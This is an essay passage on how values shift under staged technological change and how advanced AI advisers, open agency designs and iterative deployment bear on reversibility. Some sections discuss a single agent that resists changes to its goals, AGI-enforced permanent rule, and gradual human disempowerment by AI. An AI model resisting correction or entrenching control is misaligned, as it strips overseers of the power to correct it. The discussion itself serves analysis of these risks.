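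It is hard to say how much of this change contraception caused. Danaher and Sætra note that the risk of pregnancy and infection was certainly not the only reason for the taboo, and that ideologies and institutions also change morality. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to them, adds that technologies often affect morality through moral concepts. The concept of reproductive autonomy, for example, gave new medical technologies much of their moral meaning. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, which examines four historical episodes of radical moral change, also finds several mechanisms. Danaher and Sætra do not say how long any of the mechanisms on their list takes, which a council would need to know to tell whether its residents' values will shift before or after it judges a stage.

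They define a change in morality as a change in what people believe and do, and they take no position on whether what is actually right can change. Whether the later view of sex is better than the earlier one is a separate question.

### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, restate Collingridge's dilemma to allow for changing values. Early on, nobody knows how a technology will affect the values by which people will judge it. By the time this is clear, the technology is harder to control. They find two common responses inadequate. Writing scenarios about future morality requires too much speculation, while treating a technology's introduction as a social experiment means giving up on anticipating its effects.

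Kudina and Verbeek instead study values while they are changing. Their case is Google Glass, spectacles with a small display and a camera, which Google sold to a limited group of early users from 2013 and withdrew from general sale in January 2015. They examined online discussions of the device to see what people meant by privacy. They found people expressing new meanings of privacy rather than simply reporting whether Glass violated a settled norm. For instance, someone who had thought of privacy as being left alone at home might now have to decide whether she was also entitled to it on a bus, where people could always see her but could not previously record her unnoticed.

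They regard an early, limited release as the right time for such a study. People can then react to an actual object instead of a scenario, and its makers can still change the design. The resulting forecast is modest, covering the directions in which a value is already moving but not the morality of thirty years from now.

Studying online discussion makes good use of a small first stage, but people who comment online are not a cross-section of the public, and most people who argued about Glass had never worn it. A limited release also makes nearly everyone a bystander. If most people had worn Glass, they would have thought about recording as wearers too, and might have reached a different idea of privacy. Because Google withdrew the product, nobody could find out whether they would have.

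When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, later released camera glasses called Spectacles, an article for the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, predicted that they would cause much less concern than Glass had. One relevant difference was that the videos had more limited uses. But the article left open whether people would worry less for moral reasons or because they had grown comfortable with being monitored.

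### Is it lock-in if nobody wants to go back?

A stage may last because nobody can undo its effects, as with the daughters exposed to DES. It may last because people who want to end it cannot act together, like the students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok. It may also last because people could go back but do not want to, like the parents with the tracking app.

Refrigerators did not lock anyone in, because people would choose them over iceboxes even if both were new. The same test gives no answer for the app, because the result depends on which values parents use to choose. They would refuse the app if they still held the values they had before it, but would install it at once with the values they hold now. Past adoption has raised the benefit of staying, which fits the definition of lock-in, but it has done so by changing what people count as a benefit.

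One side will say that the parents have learned something. They used to fear that a watched child would never learn to cope alone, and after three years they see that their children cope well. The history of contraception supports this view up to a point. Someone who opposed sex outside marriage because it led to unwanted children had to reconsider once contraception made that rare, and she could change her mind without giving up her deeper values. People often change their views for good reasons, and a society that distrusted every such change could never improve its morals.

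The other side will say that the parents have lost the values by which the change looked bad. Perhaps their children cope no better or worse than before, and the only difference is that the parents now feel anxious when the map fails to load. Contraception supports this side too. The pill did nothing to refute someone who opposed sex outside marriage because she thought marriage sacred. Her grandchildren mostly don't share her objection, but few of them ever considered and rejected it. The objection may still have been a bad one, but its disappearance isn't evidence of that.

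How strongly later approval suggests that a stage was good depends on how readily people come to approve of bad stages. Suppose that half of all stages are good by whatever standard is correct, and that people come to approve of 90% of the good ones. If they also come to approve of 80% of the bad ones, their approval raises the probability that a stage was good from 50% to only about 53%. If they approve of only 20% of the bad ones, it rises to about 82%. Nobody knows the actual figures, and estimating them would require an independent way of telling which stages were bad.

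The reasons people give are a better guide than the level of approval. If the parents can state their old objection fairly and explain what they found out that answers it, they have probably learned something. If they can't remember why anyone minded, or if people who heard the same facts without using the app have not changed their minds, habit is the more likely explanation. The comparison with people who haven't used the app may mislead, though, because some things may be learned only through experience, and people who have only heard the facts would then be missing the part that matters.

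### Why the earlier self cannot settle the matter

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued for such a gap in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without having it and also changes what she cares about. Her main example is becoming a parent. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a woman would estimate how good her life would be with a child and without one. But she does not know what being a parent would be like for her, and by the time she does, she may have different values. She can't settle the matter by imagining it either, because a person cannot simulate herself as she will be after her preferences have changed, as McCoy and Ullman (2019) explain in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*.

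Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted are delighted, and they say you can't understand until you have done it. Their enthusiasm may show that the life is wonderful, or only that becoming a vampire makes people like being one.

Paul thinks that a would-be parent who decides by asking other parents, or by reading surveys of thousands of them, is not being true to herself, because she puts average satisfaction in place of her own view of what matters. This is a fair worry about a person choosing her own life, but it matters less for a council, which has no self to be true to and relies on statistics every day. The council's problem is that a new technology has no experienced users to survey. Once it has some, their approval is doubtful evidence, because using the technology may have changed the values by which they judge it.

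Parents who have not yet used the app cannot settle whether it is good, because they do not know what life with it is like. Once they have used it, they know this but are no better placed to judge, because they may no longer be able to feel what was attractive about an afternoon when nobody knew where the children were.

### Drifting into a big decision

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions and fails at both ends of the scale. Some decisions are too small for it. A post on the blog of Oxford University Press (2021) gives the example of taking one box of corn flakes from a shelf of identical ones, where it would make no sense to deliberate. Others are too big. In an essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, describes big decisions that she calls cases of opting, such as a defector's choice to leave an Eastern-bloc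 country for the West. They have four features:

- The choice transforms the person's beliefs and values.
- It is irrevocable, or reversible only at a prohibitive cost.
- The person knows both of these things when choosing.
- The rejected option lingers afterwards, and the person may measure the success of her life against it.

She calls such choices irrevocable for an unusual reason. A defector might return to her old country, but the choice has changed who she is, so the person who returned would not be the one who left. It may therefore be meaningless to speak of going back on the decision. The same holds, less dramatically, for the town with the app. The council could switch it off, but parents who had come to think it careless not to know where a child is would only be unhappy, and many would buy a tracker elsewhere. Restoring the earlier state would require restoring the parents' earlier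 values, which removing the app would not do.

Opting is therefore a gamble on one's future self, as Ullmann-Margalit writes in *Big Decisions* (2006), the later version of the essay. In a note, she tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He had a child, became boring in that way, and was happy. She asks how anyone could say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf they would be answering.

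People often avoid making such gambles outright. McCoy and Ullman observe that they put big decisions off, drift into them or break them into smaller pieces. Ullmann-Margalit calls it "drifting" when a person makes a series of ordinary choices and realizes only in retrospect that they have added up to a new life. Many couples, for example, think it prudent to live together before deciding whether to marry, but they may buy a sofa, then a dog, then a house, and find that they have in effect married without either of them deciding to.

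A society that changes in stages risks drifting in the same way. Dividing a change into stages makes each step small and easier to reverse, as intended, but it also removes the moment when people can see that they are choosing what kind of people to become. The self-torturer at least knows every setting on the dial from the start, but people who drift don't. Because they never rejected an alternative, they don't remember one against which to judge the result. Putting the whole series to a vote before the first stage would turn drifting back into opting, and it would give people an alternative for comparison even if the vote decided nothing else.

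Ullmann-Margalit also argued that people's most basic norms cannot rest on reasons, because every reason already belongs to some framework of norms. If so, nobody could show that parents with the app judge better or worse than they did without it. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, objects that this treats a person's beliefs as a deductive system with fixed axioms. Real beliefs are much less orderly, and people can criticise even deep ones from within when they lead to unforeseen bad results, much as scientists give up a theory that keeps failing its tests.

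Ben-Menahem grants that calling a result bad is a value judgement. Her account works if some values stay fixed while people revise others. That is probably true of the parents, who wanted happy and capable children before the app and still do. They can judge the app by that shared aim, using evidence on how the children fare. The method fails only where the old and new values disagree and neither side appeals to anything that both accept.

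### Weighing past, present and future values

For such disagreements, Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the draft of a book that appeared in 2019, proposes a calculation. The problem was personal, because he had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that adoption might change his priorities. His answer, as he later summarised it in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat oneself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Each possible outcome gets the value

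*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>,

where *u*<sub>i</sub> is how good that outcome is by the values of self *i*, and the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value in the usual way.

One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. With her present values, she would enjoy the freedom of conservation work and find police work frustrating. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. As a police officer, she would come to value conformity more, and would be very slightly happier with her work than she would be as a conservation officer with her present values.

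Suppose conservation work scores 7 out of 10 by her present values, which she would keep in that job. Police work scores 4 by her present values and 7.5 by the values she would acquire. If she gives her present values a weight of *w*, police work scores 4*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*) overall, which is more than 7 only if *w* is less than a seventh. Someone who weights her present and future values anywhere near equally should choose conservation.

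The method assumes that different selves score on the same scale. If police training would simply make Aneri rate everything a point higher, her 7.5 after training is equivalent to 6.5 on her present scale, and no weighting would favour the police. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to comparing values between selves, but a council that surveyed parents before and after the app would struggle to tell whether they were more satisfied or just scoring more generously.

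A deeper objection is that the method favors whatever changes people most. Suppose the police training changed Aneri so much that she would come to rate the job at 10. Police work would then be worth 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and she should join if she gave her present values less than half the weight. The training would have strengthened the case for the job without making the job any better. The method would likewise favor a product that made its users devoted to it.

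Pettigrew's method allows the reply that Aneri may weight her possible selves differently. She could give little weight to a self produced by indoctrination and more to one she would be glad to become. Giang, another of his characters, values seriousness above everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he plans to spend time with a friend who balances the two well. Giang's future values deserve more weight than those of a recruit drilled into conformity. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew notes that values may change from within or under outside pressure, and that philosophers have hardly considered what this means for autonomy.

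The reply is reasonable, but people must then decide whether a change of values was learning or loss before they can set the weights. The formula can only help them apply that judgment consistently across many choices.

It also fits a society less well than a person. Aneri will be alive to enjoy or regret her choice, and each of her selves has some claim on the others. The people who held the sexual morality of 1950 are mostly dead, and those born since never held it. A weighted average would give the dead a say in how the living should behave. Some people would accept that, at least for promises such as a charitable bequest, but that view needs a separate argument.

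### What a record made beforehand could preserve

A council's survey before the first stage should cover values as well as facts, because the council cannot weigh values that nobody remembers. The survey could record what parents approve of and, more usefully, why, so that people can later check whether anybody answered the parents' reasons.

Such a record must not rely on words whose meaning may shift, as the meaning of privacy did for the people discussing Glass. Suppose that before camera glasses spread, 70% of residents say they have enough privacy, and ten years later 70% still say so. The council might conclude that nothing has changed, even if the share who would object to a stranger filming them in a café has fallen from 80% to 30%. Asking about the café both times would reveal the change, because questions about particular situations keep their meaning better than questions about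 values in general.

Before the app, the council could also record whether parents would be pleased or alarmed to learn that in three years they would see nothing wrong with constant tracking. The answers would help separate parents like Giang, who want to change, from people like the man who dreaded becoming boring, though his dread did not prove that he was wrong to have the child.

A record can't preserve what it was like to hold the earlier view, or give that view any authority over people who no longer share it. Someone today can read a 1950 sermon against sex before marriage, understand every word and remain unmoved. A record also can't contain answers to questions nobody had thought to ask. Residents could hardly have told a surveyor what privacy meant around camera glasses before they had imagined such glasses.

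A similar town without the app would be a better record of the earlier values than any survey, because its people can answer new questions. But its parents would be judging something they had not experienced, so Paul's argument applies to them too. If both towns know the same facts and only the parents with the app approve of it, the council will have learned that living with the app changes people's verdict. It will still have to choose between the two verdicts, and all its voters will live with the app.

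## What guidance by advanced AI would change

The councils in the earlier examples think up their own changes and have time to discuss each one. Advanced AI could propose changes much faster than a council can, and could also forecast and monitor their effects. Together, two proposals from AI researchers suggest having AI systems draw up and assess plans for large changes, while people set the goals and approve one bounded stage at a time. AI would weaken Collingridge's knowledge premise if it made effects known sooner, and his power premise if it made changes easier to undo.

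### Plans from machines, approval from people

In *Notes on AI for Complex, Consequential Problems*, Eric Drexler of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI describes an "open agency". Suppose a region wants to halve its road traffic. People would give this goal and a budget to several AI models, which might draft fifty plans. Other AI systems would criticise and compare the plans, and most would be rejected. Separate systems would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own time limit and budget, while independent monitors reported the results so that people could revise the remaining steps.

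Drexler contrasts this with a single powerful agent that plans and acts for itself. People might have only one chance to set such an agent's goals, and it might resist later changes to them. AI researchers call an agent that accepts such changes corrigible, whereas Collingridge applied the word to decisions. An open agency should be corrigible in the researchers' sense, because its planning models treat a goal as an instruction for one task. It is less clear whether its decisions would be corrigible in Collingridge's sense, because Drexler does not say how long a step should run before people judge it, or how they would undo it.

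*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad), proposes a more formal version. AI services would help people build a scientific model of the world that they can understand, and would help them state what they want in its terms. Other systems would search for policies that provably meet these requirements in the model. Before a policy took effect, its stakeholders would receive reports on the policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to adopt it, perhaps by weighted vote.

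He also wants the policy to expire. A system rewarded only for what happens before a deadline has no reason to secure its own position after it. His founders might set the limit at "some number of decades", long enough to make progress on the harder problem of aligning AI with human values, but short enough to limit the harm if the policy locks something in. Decades would be enough to judge most of the effects described in earlier sections. However, the deadline ends only the AI's mandate and doesn't undo what people have built or given up by then. The post is an early draft, and davidad added a note in 2024 saying that a later research programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely superseded it.

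### What AI could learn sooner

Before a stage can be judged, an effect must occur, somebody must detect it, and people must then agree on what it means. AI could shorten the time needed for detection and perhaps for agreement.

The history of DES suggests how much time this could save. Suppose that 50,000 exposed daughters were born each year from 1941, that 1 in 1,000 developed the cancer, and that the cases were spread evenly over the ages from 14 to 22. By the end of 1956 there would have been about 17 cases across the United States. A system that compared every diagnosis with the mother's prescriptions would probably have found the link by then, fifteen years before Herbst published it, cutting the judging time from 31 years to about 16. Computing could not have shortened nearly all of those 16 years, because the daughters had to reach the ages at which the cancer appears.

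AI can sometimes predict harm before it appears by reasoning from known science, as Molina and Rowland did with CFCs. An AI system that checked the chemistry of every new industrial gas might have raised the same concern decades earlier, if scientists had already measured the necessary reactions.

AI could also help with effects that nobody has thought of. In davidad's design, some services look for futures that the agreed model allows but people would find very surprising. Others look for futures that satisfy everything people have asked for but that they would still hate. A town that had asked only for shorter journeys could see in advance that the navigation app would send 1,000 cars an hour past people's houses. This is more systematic than relying on a committee to imagine such effects, but it can reveal only futures that the model can represent. The model would need to include traffic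 and, for the tracking app, how parents' values change.

Early signs can also save time, but only if people know which signs matter. Doctors learned that adenosis mattered only after the first cancers. Researchers may be able to predict how well people will read at 30 from their reading scores at 13, because they have followed earlier generations to that age. When a change has no precedent, nobody has yet seen how the early signs relate to the final effect.

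The same difficulty affects forecasts. Suppose people put the chance that a stage is harmful at 20%, and an AI system forecasts that it is harmless. If the system is right 90% of the time about both harmful and harmless stages, the chance of harm falls to 2.7%. If it is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 14%. Researchers can quickly measure the system's accuracy on questions about next month, but on questions about fifteen years ahead they must either wait or test it on the past. It may already know the answers to questions about the past, and past changes came more slowly than the ones it now proposes.

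Better analysis also cannot always replace a trial that is both long and wide. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a short, wide trial and a long, narrow one may together reveal less than a long, wide one, however well an AI system understands the results.

### Cheaper to undo, but quicker to depend on

AI has the best chance of reducing switching costs in software, where companies often keep old programs because rewriting them would take years. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described porting 535,496 lines of code (converting them to run in a different language or system) in 11 days. This is one developer's account of his own project, and a port is easier to check than most changes because the new program should behave exactly like the old one. Even if AI typically saves much less time, some technical decisions that used to be nearly permanent may become easy to revise.

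AI could also make it cheaper to maintain an old system beside a new one. In the town that gave up cash, an AI system could manage the few remaining coin boxes and predict when the bank counter would need staff. Letting every passenger choose how to pay could then cost much less than the £0.4 million a year in the earlier example.

AI would do less to reduce the other causes of entrenchment. Even if a town could replace its accounting software in a week instead of two years, its clerks would still have to learn the new program. Easier conversion also does nothing to reduce the influence of companies that profit from the present system, and AI may make lobbying cheaper for them. It helps most where the work of switching falls on machines rather than people.

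The same speed can make people depend on a change sooner. If a new system takes three months to build instead of two years, other firms have less time to watch it and may build on it before the first complaints arrive. In the earliest version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman give chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a technology that society might be unable to withdraw even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

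### A stage adopted in two years and judged after fifteen

Suppose a country introduces AI tutors in its primary schools over two years. It would take fifteen years to find out whether people taught this way can learn something difficult by themselves as adults, because children who start at six must first reach 21. Assume that the reversal window lasts three times as long as adoption, or six years, since publishers, teacher-training colleges and parents adjust at a pace set by how fast the tutors spread.

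Now suppose that AI cuts adoption to three months, and then that better monitoring halves the judging time.

| | Adopted in 2 years | Adopted in 3 months | Adopted in 3 months, judging time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging time (*J*) | 15 years | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| Reversal window (*R*) | 6 years | 9 months | 9 months |
| *J* divided by *R* | 2.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Children who start with tutors before the effects are known | 1.40 million | 1.49 million | 0.74 million |
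| Later stages begun by then, if each follows straight after the last | 7 | 59 | 29 |

The reversal window shrinks to an eighth of its length, while the judging time only halves. The stage already failed the condition *J* < *R* and now fails it by a much wider margin. To meet it, the country would have to judge the tutors within nine months.

For the children, however, faster monitoring matters more than faster adoption. Cutting adoption to three months exposes only about 90,000 more children, because nearly all of them would have had tutors anyway. Halving the time taken to judge the tutors spares 750,000. If the tutors do lasting harm, these figures matter more than the window for ending the practice, because ending it would not undo the harm.

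The figures in the last row affect the cost of going back. If the country's stages depend on one another as the cashless town's did, the earlier formula puts the cost of returning to the start at £13.6 million for 8 stages, £414 million for 60 and £117 million for 30. Even with judgment twice as fast, returning would cost almost nine times as much as if the country had used no AI.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the window shrinks in proportion to adoption time. AI would not make parents choose schools or young people choose careers any faster. If the window instead lasts until four years after adoption is complete, AI shortens it only from 6 years to 4.25, while cutting the judging time from 15 years to 7.5, so the two come closer together. If AI also halves the cost of undoing the tutors' introduction at every point, and that cost rises steadily over time, the window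 doubles to 8.5 years. That is a year longer than the judging time, so the stage escapes the dilemma. Under the first assumption, the same saving would lengthen the window only to eighteen months. Whether AI helps with a particular stage therefore depends largely on how quickly those affected come to rely on the change. An organisation whose computers adapt to a new system overnight is in much more danger than a town whose residents adapt over several years.

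The country could also wait for each judgment before starting the next stage. Ten stages would then take 150 years, or 75 with the better monitoring, however quickly schools adopted the tutors. AI that speeds up only the building would save such a country almost no time, and a government that has paid for it will be tempted to stop waiting. It would do better to have AI design a different trial for each of ten regions and to run all ten at once. The results would then all arrive after fifteen years, but the country would still not know how the changes interacted or how any of them worked nationwide.

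### Bounded periods that add up to permanent ones

All these calculations assume that people want to keep the power to reverse a stage. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers rulers who want the opposite. It uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in when the range of ways it might turn out in the long run shrinks sharply. This definition is broader than the one used for keyboards and apps, because it includes a state that rulers could change but never will.

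The essay describes how a ruler could turn a short hold on power into a permanent one. A world government that is almost sure to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40. By the end of the third period it would have ruled for 70 years, though no period looked permanent when it began. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

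That technology would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. A government could train an AGI to enforce a particular constitution, put loyal machines in the army and police, and store copies of the original system in several places. From time to time, it could reload an original copy to check that the working versions had not drifted. This stage would be designed so that it could not be reversed. It may be popular, because its rulers could design the beings who come after them to approve of it. Their approval would be even weaker evidence that the stage was good than the approval of parents who have grown used to the tracking app.

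According to Forethought, advanced AI could model complex systems precisely and forecast further ahead, so leaders would be less likely to lose power through a mistake. Such mistakes have been one way societies got rid of bad arrangements. Forecasts that help the public recognize a bad stage could also help a government anticipate opposition to it.

Some binding commitments can be worth making before people know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a race for advanced AI, and the winner will get £90 billion and the loser £10 billion. If losing £40 billion would hurt each country more than gaining £40 billion would help it, both would rather be sure of £50 billion, so both benefit from agreeing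 now to share equally. Once the race is over, the winner has no reason to sign such an agreement, and it will withdraw from an earlier one if it can. The countries therefore cannot make this deal if either insists on being able to reverse every stage.

### The adviser as the entrenched technology

MacAskill's rulers lock things in deliberately, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without anyone intending it. Ordinary incentives might lead AI to take over more and more of the work in the systems through which people influence society. This could become an existential catastrophe even if no AI system seized power and no single advance was dramatic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route, in which AI displaces people from paid work, they can no longer afford what they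 need, and they lose their autonomy. Regulators who look for one dangerous system will not find it, because the weakness comes from society's reliance on many systems.

The argument applies especially to an AI system that advises on staged change. Suppose a regional planning office has 40 planners when it starts using one. The AI system writes better plans than they do, so the office does not replace the 15% who leave each year. Thirteen planners remain after seven years and eleven after eight. If the region needs at least twelve people to plan without AI, it loses the ability to give up the adviser during the eighth year, even though cancelling the subscription would still be easy. By then, it may still be years before anyone can judge the first stages that the adviser recommended.

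Losing the ability to do without the adviser is a different problem from being unable to reverse one stage. A region that regrets a traffic plan can ask the adviser how to undo it, but a region that wants to replace the adviser has to rely on the adviser's own advice to do so. Every later stage also depends on the adviser, so a bias in its advice affects them all, and people may never see the alternatives it does not propose.

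Approval can also lose its meaning without any change in the rules. If a council has 200 hours a year for large decisions and the adviser proposes 10 stages a year, the councillors have 20 hours for each. If it proposes 400, they have half an hour for each. They will probably rely on summaries, which the adviser can write more quickly than anyone else. People will still approve every stage, as the proposal requires, but few will know what they have approved.

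### The lock-in hypothesis

A society could also lose its independent judgment if people form their views by consulting AI and AI forms its views from theirs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the model, 100 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a stage on children's reading. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement with some random error. People tell the AI system their current estimate and how sure they are, and it combines all the estimates and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as a separate opinion, although it already includes her own. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and tells the AI system she is more sure of her estimate, and the process repeats.

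Let *p*(*t*) be the certainty a person is entitled to from her own *t* measurements, which grows by the same amount each round. Let *q*<sub>H</sub> be the certainty she actually feels and *q*<sub>A</sub> that of the AI system. With *N* − 1 people, they change as follows:

*q*<sub>H</sub>(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + λ₂*q*<sub>A</sub>(*t*)

*q*<sub>A</sub>(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + λ₁(*N* − 1)*q*<sub>H</sub>(*t*)

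Here λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives each person's stated certainty, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI system's. A weight of 1 counts the stated certainty in full, and 0.1 counts a tenth of it. Substituting one equation into the other shows that a person's recycled certainty is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ every two rounds. If this number is below 1, recycled certainty fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, recycled certainty grows exponentially while the evidence grows only steadily, so later measurements stop mattering and the group settles on a wrong value.

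With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 on both sides is enough to meet the condition. If both trust levels are 0.2, the product of group size and the two levels is 4. After twenty rounds, recycled certainty has then grown about a million times, while each person's own evidence has grown twenty times. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of this product. At 0.9 the groups converged on the truth, at 1.0 they moved towards it but were overconfident, and at 1.1 every group settled on a false value. They note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so a large population does not automatically meet the condition.

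A belief counts as "false" here even if it is only slightly wrong. The group's final estimate averages many early measurements, so in the example with trust of 0.2 it would typically be within about a tenth of one person's measurement error of the truth. The group's certainty is a more serious problem for staged change. If a stage is harmless in its first years and becomes harmful later, the group will go on believing the early results, because no realistic amount of new evidence can change its estimate.

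In the simulation, a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model read all their opinions and published a summary, and each person then revised her opinion. The simulated people believed this copy was an expert. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. On one topic, opinions started in two opposing camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language. It is weak evidence about real people, since the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new facts about the topic.

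The real conversations came from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year on another website. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and measured how widely spread they were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

The researchers tested two predictions. The first was that users' concepts would become less diverse over time. This happened among GPT-4 users, but the concepts of GPT-3.5 users became more diverse. The second was that diversity would start to fall faster whenever a new version replaced an old one, because the new version had learned from more recent users. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures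 pointed towards a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why diversity dropped. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests for them. A narrower range of topics also does not show that beliefs have become fixed, since people can discuss the same few subjects and disagree about all of them. The model is still useful as a warning against counting one opinion twice. A council could do this if it asks its AI adviser whether residents like a stage when residents have asked the same adviser what to think of it.

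### What could keep the adviser replaceable

Drexler's answer to entrenchment would be to use many AI advisers, so that if one model proposes a bad plan, others can criticise it, and no single system holds all the knowledge. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each of five critics misses a flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they learned from the same data and share the same blind spot, all five may miss it 20% of the time.

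A comment on *the open agency model*, a discussion of the idea on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that a system may drift somewhere nobody wants even if every part behaves well, as markets and political parties can. Having many parts doesn't make a system's goals easy to change either, as corporations and totalitarian regimes show. The comment recommends checking particular designs instead of assuming that an open agency is easy to redirect. This seems right, and Drexler accepts that safety may require a degree of coordination between people that is hard to achieve.

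Another reply is that a society that changes in stages could interrupt AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A society could instead keep the same AI adviser for ten years, for instance, while it checked the adviser's early recommendations. But it would need people who could tell whether the advice had been good, and a competitor that kept upgrading would pressure it to stop waiting.

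People also depend on experts already. A patient cannot check her surgeon's technique, and few councillors could design a bridge. They remain in control because they can consult another surgeon or engineer and because they eventually see the results. The worry about AI advisers is strongest where people have neither safeguard, as when all the available advisers are similar and the results take a generation to appear.

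Some protections follow from the models. To keep the feedback loop below its threshold, a government could judge a stage by direct measurements, such as tests of whether former pupils can learn without a tutor, and keep those measurements out of the adviser's training until it had published its verdict. It could also ask residents for their opinions before they consult AI about the stage. Qiu and colleagues mention that people checking facts and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion both work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are.

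Planning without AI, like the town's coin boxes, remains an option only if people keep using it. The planning office could pay twelve planners £60,000 a year each, £720,000 in total, to keep producing their own plans. The region would also have to carry out some of those plans, even when the AI adviser had a better one.

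## Evidence from the staged release of AI systems

AI companies release new systems in stages and defend this as a way for society to learn. Since 2019 they have reversed some of these steps within days, but they have also taken steps that nobody can reverse.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would publish only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. OpenAI published three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model.

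OpenAI later made this a general strategy and called it iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition gives people time to adapt the economy, write regulation and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, so that experience with each helps to make the next one safe. If advanced AI came in one leap instead, it argues, people would learn little about it from today's systems.

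Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives the latest version of the strategy in *Our principles* (2026). He writes that people must come to terms with each new level of AI as it arrives, and that they need time to understand it, integrate it into their lives and decide together how to proceed. In addition to iterative deployment, he expects periods when the company will have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers before going further, and he promises that it will "course-correct".

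Altman lists integrating a technology alongside understanding it, but for Collingridge the two conflict, because integrating a technology means entrenching it. OpenAI can correct its course by changing the next model, but its strategy does not provide for returning society to an earlier level of AI. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, apply the dilemma to generative AI and cite research that found many of the technology's risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

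Altman also says that the worry about publishing GPT-2 was "misplaced" in retrospect. The release turned out to be harmless, so the fear was wrong, but nine months of caution may still have been reasonable when nobody knew the outcome. OpenAI has since changed how it describes that caution. In the version thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called it "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. On its page, the company now calls it "outsized" and says that it "initially" held GPT-2 back.

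The Decoder, a technology news site, remarks that learning from products in use suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. This gives the company a reason to keep stages short, though it does not refute the argument. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026. A limited set of organisations got it first, and ChatGPT's paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities. A stage of a few days can reveal faults and some kinds of misuse, but nothing about how people learn or find work. Tewari warns that advice to start small is incomplete unless it specifies whether the lessons carry over to full scale.

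OpenAI accepts that staged release has limits. Its *AI progress and recommendations* considers a future in which superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, spreads faster than society can adapt in the "normal way". In an interview with POLITICO, reported in UNIAN's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*, Altman said he would not restrict access to AI even if that guaranteed there would be no large hacks or fraud, because he expects far more benefit than harm. He did call catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control, unacceptable. Learning by release can work for harms like hacks and fraud because people survive them and can apply what they learned.

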